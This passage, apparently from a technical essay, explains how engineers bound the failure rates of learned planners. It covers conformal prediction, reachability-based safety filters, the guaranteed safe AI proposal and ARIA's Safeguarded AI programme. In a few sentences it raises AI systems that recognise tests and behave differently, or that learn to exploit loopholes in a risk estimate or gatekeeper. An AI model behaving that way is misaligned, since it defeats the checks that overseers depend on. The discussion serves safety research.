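A failure increases the number of runs required much more under conservative Bayesian inference than under the rule of three. The engineers now also need prior knowledge of a lower limit on *h*. With 90% prior confidence and a lower limit of 1 in a million, one collision raises the requirement from 7,500 runs to about 50,000. With a lower limit of 1 in 100 million, it rises to about 91,000, and with no lower limit, no number of clean runs is enough. This is because a sceptic can suppose that the planner, if good, would practically never fail, which makes the collision overwhelming evidence that it is bad.

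Salako and Muhammad found a further difficulty when a system can fail in two ways. Their example is a monitor that checks each planned manoeuvre and can either stop a safe one or allow a dangerous one. If the assessor sets a lower limit only on the total failure rate, a single failure of known type permanently reduces the conservative confidence to zero, because the sceptic can suppose that a good monitor makes only the other kind of mistake. Confidence can recover if the assessor sets a separate lower limit for each kind.

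If the log records that a failure occurred but not which kind, this objection does not arise in the calculation, and the resulting confidence is higher. Salako and Muhammad warn that such results can be "dangerously optimistic", even when the assessor has tried to use the data cautiously. A planner's log should at least distinguish missed hazards from false alarms.

### When some failures are much worse than others

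So far, we have assumed that every collision costs 100,000. Real collisions range from a scratched bumper to several deaths, and a plan's expected cost depends on the average severity as well as the hazard probability. If severity is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that a few very bad outcomes account for most of the average, a bound on how often failures happen does not usefully limit their expected cost.

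A standard model of this is the Pareto distribution. If *x*₀ is the smallest cost of a collision,

P(cost > *x*, given a collision) = (*x*₀/*x*)^α

and the mean cost is α*x*₀/(α − 1) when α is above 1. A lower α means a heavier tail, and when α is 1 or less the mean is infinite. The table takes a smallest cost of 20,000 and a hazard probability of 1 in 10,000.

| α | Median cost of a collision | Mean cost of a collision | Share of expected cost from the worst 1% of collisions | Expected collision cost per run |
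|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28,000 | 40,000 | 10% | 4 |
| 1.25 | 35,000 | 100,000 | 40% | 10 |
| 1.05 | 39,000 | 420,000 | 80% | 42 |
| 1 | 40,000 | infinite | – | infinite |

A typical collision looks much the same in every row, so an engineer who had seen ten collisions could not tell the second row from the third. But the fast plan is the better choice in the second row and clearly the worse one in the third. The engineer would need about 100 collisions, or a million runs, to see one from the worst 1%.

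People write the cost function, so they can give it a maximum. After *n* clean runs, the expected cost of failures is then at most about 3/*n* times that maximum. If the maximum is 100 million, the bound after 27,200 clean runs is still about 11,000 per run. Reducing it to 10 would take about 30 million clean runs. Setting a lower maximum would also reduce the bound, but only by making the planner give less weight to the worst outcomes.

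Driving data show the same pattern. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes that didn't involve a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. Such crashes are plentiful, but engineers can learn almost nothing from them about fatal ones. Waymo counts serious injuries and deaths together because a technology that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to improve safety if serious injuries were counted alone. But the combined count gives a death the same weight as a broken leg, so engineers who want to estimate expected cost need a separate bound for each level of severity.

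### What the rules require

Regulators mostly don't ask for a statistical demonstration of this kind. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 26262 covers components that malfunction, while ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but aren't good enough for the situation. A predictor that misses a hazard even though all its hardware is working falls under ISO 21448. Salako and Muhammad describe that standard as a framework for arguing that a vehicle avoids unreasonable risk, with measures for design, testing and operation. ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate, so the manufacturer has to choose a target and justify it.

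The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but a footnote gives a suggested figure of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 miles per hour, this is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the American rate for human drivers. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death. Waymo's whole record covers a little over a third of that distance. Manufacturers may use other measures and methods if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk.

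The same regulation has firm requirements for particular situations. At speeds up to 60 kilometres per hour, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must slow by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. Testers can check such requirements in a few runs on a track, but the requirements cover only hazards that somebody anticipated.

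The United Nations has prepared rules that would apply much more widely. Their central standard is performing "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, 2026, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Under the draft, the manufacturer presents a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The draft sets no single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley (2026) in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) indicate that the rules rely more on the safety case, audits of how the manufacturer manages safety and monitoring after launch than on tests with a pass mark. Manufacturers must also show that their simulators are credible (UN News, 2026). The binding version, UN Regulation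 185, isn't yet in force. Under a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026.

A competent and careful driver is a higher standard than the one in Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo tests its software in simulation against a model of a sober driver who is watching the road. But nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated, and no amount of mileage could show directly that a car meets the standard.

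## Guarantees calculated with the predictor

A *certificate* is a bound on how often a plan or planner fails, together with the assumptions under which the bound holds. Failure-free testing and the rule of three give one kind of certificate, but for a rare hazard they require more runs than most engineers can carry out. For other certificates, engineers also use the predictor, and derive a bound for the plan from measurements of the predictor's past errors or from a proof about a model of the world.

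### Keeping a measured distance

*Conformal prediction* turns a predictor's past errors into a safety margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the basic version, which for a car passing a pedestrian works like this:

1. Engineers record *N* pedestrians whose paths the predictor never saw in training. These are the calibration runs.
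2. For each pedestrian, they find the largest distance between the forecast and actual positions at any step up to the horizon.
3. They choose a failure level *a*, sort the *N* errors from smallest to largest, and take the error in place (*N* + 1)(1 − *a*), rounded up. This is the radius.
4. The planner accepts only plans that stay at least the radius, plus a fixed clearance, away from the forecast position at every step.

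With 99 calibration runs and a failure level of 5%, the radius is the 95th smallest error. If the radius is 1.2 metres and the engineers want half a metre of clearance, the car must stay 1.7 metres from the forecast position. The method works because a new pedestrian's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 old errors. Only the last five places are beyond the radius, so the new error is within it with at least 95% probability.

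This reasoning holds even for a poor predictor, which just gets a larger radius. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022), which describes an early planner of this kind, makes no assumptions about the predictor. The calibration runs don't have to include a collision either. If pedestrians don't react to the car, the same recordings can be used to certify a plan that nobody has driven.

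But a low failure level needs many runs. With 99 runs and a failure level of 0.5%, the formula asks for the 100th smallest error, which doesn't exist. The radius is then infinite and no plan qualifies. A finite radius requires

*N* ≥ 1/*a* − 1

A failure level of 1 in 100,000 requires 99,999 runs, and the radius is then the largest error in any of them. If one pedestrian in the recordings unexpectedly ran six metres, the car would have to stay more than six metres from every pedestrian's forecast position, which is impossible on most streets.

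The rule of three would require 300,000 clean runs for the same level, but its guarantee is stronger. The conformal guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. With 99,999 runs, there is a 37% chance that pedestrians will exceed the radius calculated from the engineers' set more often than 1 time in 100,000. To be 95% confident that this won't happen, the engineers would also need about 300,000 runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a version that gives this kind of confidence, but it relies on a looser inequality and would need about 15 billion runs at this level. That version is practical only for failure levels of a few percent.

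The guarantee also holds only on average over pedestrians. Suppose 1% of them are children chasing a ball, and the predictor is always badly wrong about these children. At a failure level of 1%, the radius could cover every other pedestrian and none of the children. The guarantee would still hold, but it would be useless whenever a child ran out.

### When the planner changes the errors

The ranking argument assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the calibration runs. A planner can break this assumption by choosing actions that were rare in those runs.

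Mittal and Gupta (2026) measured the effect in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* with a published predictor and 192 recorded movements of a real robot arm. The predictor was less accurate for larger movements. They drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones, without changing the predictor or the arm. The table shows how often the outcome fell within a radius that should have covered 90% of cases.

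| Difference between calibration and test | Ordinary method | With reweighting | With weights capped at 5 | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

The remedy is to weight each calibration case by how much more often it occurs under the new planner, as in off-policy evaluation. Mittal and Gupta estimated the weights by training a classifier to tell calibration cases from test cases, which requires no test outcomes. Their test was easy because the difference between calibration and test cases depended on a single number, which they gave to the classifier. But a planner that searches thousands of plans can change its actions in ways nobody has listed.

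Reweighting also raises the number of runs needed. In the strongest shift, the largest movements were 20 times as common in the test as in calibration. Engineers would need about 2 million calibration runs to get a finite radius for such a movement at a failure level of 1 in 100,000.

Pedestrians also react to the car, which creates what Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem. When the engineers recalibrate and get a smaller radius, the planner drives closer, pedestrians behave differently, and the radius may no longer be valid. The researchers start with a radius wide enough to be safe, such as two metres, and reduce it gradually. After each change of plan, they collect new runs, calculate a new radius, and add an allowance for how far pedestrians could depart from their previous paths in response to the next change.

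The method worked in simulations of a car with a pedestrian and of a quadcopter. But engineers need a limit on how strongly people react to a small change in the car's driving to calculate the allowance. There may be no useful limit if a slight change in speed can decide whether someone crosses. The engineers must also start with a radius they know is safe.

*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, 2026) deals with changes in surroundings, such as denser traffic. The planner observes the current density, and a generative model produces synthetic traffic of that density for calibration. The radius includes an allowance for differences between synthetic and real traffic, so the method also requires a bound on those differences.

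### Proofs about a model

Conformal prediction is also a way to approximate a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability of failure directly. The planner looks for

the plan with the lowest cost, subject to P(hazard) ≤ *a*

If the planner calculates this probability with the predictor, the result depends on the predictor's estimates and can differ from the true probability, which is why the fast plan passed a hard limit of 1 in 10,000 earlier. A conformal radius uses the predictor's measured errors instead of its probabilities.

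*Reachability analysis* gives a stronger result than sampling because it calculates every state that a system can reach under any disturbance within stated limits. It can also work backwards to find every state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can always brake at 6 metres per second squared or more. It needs at most 34 metres to stop, so it can always avoid a stationary obstacle further away than that, with no remaining probability of failure.

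On a wet road, the same car may brake at only 3 metres per second squared and need 67 metres to stop. The proof is still correct for the braking it assumes, but the real car no longer brakes that hard. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that classical reachability methods assume known dynamics and a well-specified set of failures. With a learned predictor, engineers have neither an exact description of the dynamics nor a guarantee that the predictor's errors stay within limits.

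### A filter that reacts to prediction errors

Cao and Bansal combine reachability with conformal prediction in a *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action and can replace it with a safer one. The filter uses a learned safety value, which is roughly how close the robot would come to failure from a given state if it acted as safely as possible from then on. A negative value means failure is unavoidable. A network learns these values from the predictor's imagined runs, so the predictor's mistakes carry over to them.

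To allow for this, the filter compares each forecast with the state it infers from the next observation. It uses the size of recent errors to set a radius around the next forecast, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value. If that value is too low, a safe policy takes over. An error outside the radius makes the next radius larger, and an error inside it allows a smaller one. In the experiments, one error outside the radius had as much effect as four inside it, so the radius settled where about one error in five exceeded it. Cao and Bansal calculate a fixed maximum from earlier runs to stop the radius from growing indefinitely.

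Cao and Bansal first tested the filter on a simulated car that reached a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Disagreement within an ensemble hardly changed there, and the comparison filters let the car hit an obstacle. The new filter detected larger prediction errors and steered the car away in time.

In a second test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 120 recorded throws, half of which had failed, with each of four filters, for a total of 480 runs. Some replays included a sudden jerk or gave the predictor out-of-date camera images. With out-of-date images, the new filter rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other three. Because the actions were recorded, the test doesn't show how the arm would have continued its task after an intervention. In a separate simulated task, the new filter avoided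 many failures, but its interventions sometimes left the arm unable to finish.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. For the settings on the real arm, in at least 75% of runs, the share of steps with a larger error is at most

45% + 17/(number of steps)

A ten-second run has 150 steps, so the bound allows larger errors on 56% of them. The bound doesn't limit how often the robot fails, and Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. They add that the filter's interventions may violate the proof's assumptions if the earlier runs contained no such recovery actions. The filter also takes about 40 milliseconds per step, more than twice as long as the others.

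Like any method that relies on observed errors, the filter reacts too late if the collision is the first sign of a hazard, as with a glass barrier that the predictor doesn't recognise. The safety value may not help either, because the network has to learn to recognise failure from examples. In the tomato experiment, 150 of the 500 training runs ended in failure.

### Certifying starting states

A certificate can cover a set of starting states instead of a single plan. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) begin with a set classified as safe using a simple model, for example by reachability analysis. They then use a more detailed simulator to bound the share of starting states in the set that lead to failure.

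Their method first searches for a failure-prone region. It then draws a share *s* of its starts from that region and the rest from the natural distribution, and weights the results accordingly. Mixing in natural starts keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − *s*). With *N* simulated trials, a weighted failure rate *m* and a variance *v* of the weighted results, the failure probability is, with confidence 1 − β, at most

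*m* + √(2*v* ln(2/β)/*N*) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(*N* − 1)(1 − *s*)]

The last term allows for failures that the search has missed. In the earlier importance-sampling example, the test usually missed a glass barrier and gave a hazard probability of 1 in 100,000 when the true probability was 3 in 100,000. With the same 20,000 trials and maximum weight of 2, this formula would give a 95% upper bound of about 87 in 100,000. This bound is valid, but it is 29 times the true probability.

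Dietrich and colleagues tested their bound on a simulated car that must brake without hitting the one ahead. They calculated the set of starting states from which the car should avoid a collision if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, then simulated a car that braked at only 3. About 0.85% of starts led to a collision, and their bound approached this figure much faster than a bound from plain sampling. The gain was small for a simulated quadrotor with a 12-dimensional state. The true rate there was about 1.37%, and after a million trials their bound was 1.38% and the plain-sampling bound was 1.43%.

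These failures are far more common than the hazards that matter most in driving. For rarer failures, the last term becomes a problem. With half the trials from the failure-prone region and 95% confidence, getting the bound down to 1 in 100,000 takes at least 1.7 million trials, even if none fails. That many trials may be feasible in a simulator, but the certificate then covers only the simulator and the distribution of starts that the engineers chose.

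### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. They propose three components: a *world model* that describes how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a proof or probability bound showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In LeCun's planner, the predictor corresponds to the world model and the guardrail costs correspond to the safety specification. The planner has no verifier, because finding the plan with the lowest predicted cost doesn't establish any bound on that cost.

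Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case with the limits of testing. Testers can miss serious failures, conditions can change after a test, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise the test and behave differently. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. As the theory of civil engineering developed, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

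Dalrymple and colleagues rank six options for the world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator comes second from the bottom. Models that experts have fully audited rank higher, and models with a proven link to the laws of physics rank higher still. For a self-driving car, they suggest a model that combines expert-written and learned parts. Monitors would check during each drive whether the model's assumptions still held. If they didn't, a backup system would take over and maintain a smaller set of core safety rules.

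A guarantee can also allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*

Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma contains the same expression. If ε is 1 in 100,000, a proof covering 100 steps leaves a failure probability of up to 1 in 1,000, as high as the fast plan's. Lowering that limit to 1 in 100,000 would require an ε of 1 in 10 million.

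### The most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a way to bound the risk when nobody knows which model is right. They compare it to consulting a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. The true probability of harm can't exceed the highest estimate from any member, whereas a majority vote may miss a danger that only the correct member sees.

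Some members' theories are much less plausible than others, so the method gives each theory a prior probability and updates it with the data. It keeps a theory only if its updated probability is above a set share of the combined probability of all theories at least as probable. The paper proves that if this share is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is a valid bound at all times. The data don't have to come from a fixed distribution, so the planner can change its behaviour as it learns.

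Suppose engineers start with two equally plausible theories of the fast plan. One gives it a collision probability of 1 in 100,000, and the other gives it 1 in 1,000. With δ at 5%, the pessimistic theory stays on the committee until the fast plan has completed about 3,700 clean runs. Until then, the planner assigns the fast plan a cost of 100 and chooses the slow plan. If the pessimistic theory is true, the fast plan has only a 2.5% chance of completing that many runs without a collision.

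This takes far fewer than the 27,200 clean runs that the rule of three requires for the fast plan, but only because the engineers considered just two possible rates. If the true collision probability were 1 in 5,000, there would be a 48% chance of completing the 3,700 runs without a collision, and the bound would then be 20 times too low. The proof requires the committee to include the true theory. Adding many more theories makes this more likely, but some of them will wrongly predict disaster for harmless actions.

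Bengio and colleagues saw both problems in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions and tried to earn high rewards, but a reward above a set limit caused an explosion. When the method kept a wide range of theories, it rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When it kept only the most plausible theories, explosions were frequent. Settings in between did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The true theory was always one of at most 1,024 candidates, few enough for a computer to check one by one.

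For a learned predictor of traffic, engineers would have to approximate both the probabilities and the search for the most cautious theory. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of these approximations as an open problem. They also ask how to keep the agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate, which would be another form of model exploitation.

### A proof about the model or the world

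The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that its proofs apply to a model of the world, not to the world itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal leaves the problem unsolved because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

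In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson describes how engineers used a formal tool to check that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain internal faults. The proof did not cover the landing itself or a defective transistor, and by one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Dickson notes that makers of self-driving cars similarly use formal methods on parts of the system, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash.

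Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection. They reply that a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. They also argue that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This is a real advantage, because engineers can challenge an assumption once it is written down. But for a rare hazard, the assumption is that ε is below about 1 in 10 million, and engineers have no easy way to check that.

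They add that an AI system that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate understanding of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true of a system that causes harm deliberately, but a planner that misses a hazard is dangerous because its model is poor.

Steve Omohundro, who proposed a related programme with Max Tegmark, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, and that the fundamental physical laws relevant to everyday life are already known. Another commenter replied that engineers can rarely derive a real system's behaviour from those laws, and instead rely on measurements and generous safety margins.

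Omohundro's point about design seems the more useful one for planners. It is very hard to prove anything about a car in city traffic. If the same car operates at low speed on a fenced site with no pedestrians, the model only has to be accurate about the fence, the brakes and the other machines, all of which engineers can inspect.

### From vehicles to software

The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has moved towards systems that are easier to model. Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple was the first to direct, is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It originally aimed to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's proposals.

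ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would drop its plan to develop specialised AI, because general models were improving faster than expected. The programme's new director is Nora Ammann. The updated thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof, and describes international agreement on a gatekeeper as less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

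The applications of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now focus on cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, eight projects will share £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the existing ones will finish. It attributes the change to the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence. The change weakens the main objection, because a program's code describes exactly what the program does, while no exact description exists for a physical setting such as a street.

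Even for software, Ammann expects people to remain responsible for the hardest part. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must "understand and audit carefully". The open problems must also be solved before a planner could rely on the bound from Bengio and his co-authors.

### A certificate within a safety case

Assurance engineers, whose job is to justify confidence in a system's safety, treat a certificate as one piece of evidence. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes prediction from assurance. A predictor may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. An assurance engineer also needs to know what happens to this car when visibility drops, how the car detects the change and what it does next. Zou describes assurance as a process that continues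 throughout a system's life and combines evidence, analysis, testing, monitoring and structured argument.

In a safety case for the car and the pedestrian, the conformal radius would support only the claim that pedestrians rarely move further from their forecast positions than the planner allows. Other evidence would have to show that the calibration streets resemble those where the car will drive, that the sensors detect pedestrians, and that the car can stop safely when no plan keeps the required distance.

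Engineers can check part of this argument while the car is in service. Suppose they choose a failure level of 1% and calibrate with 10,000 runs. In the next 10,000 encounters, about 100 pedestrians should move beyond the radius, nearly all without a collision. If 150 do, the streets or the pedestrians' behaviour has probably changed, and the engineers can withdraw the certificate before anyone is hurt. If the count stays near 100, the certificate still holds at the 1% level, but a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 encounters could still be missing from the data.
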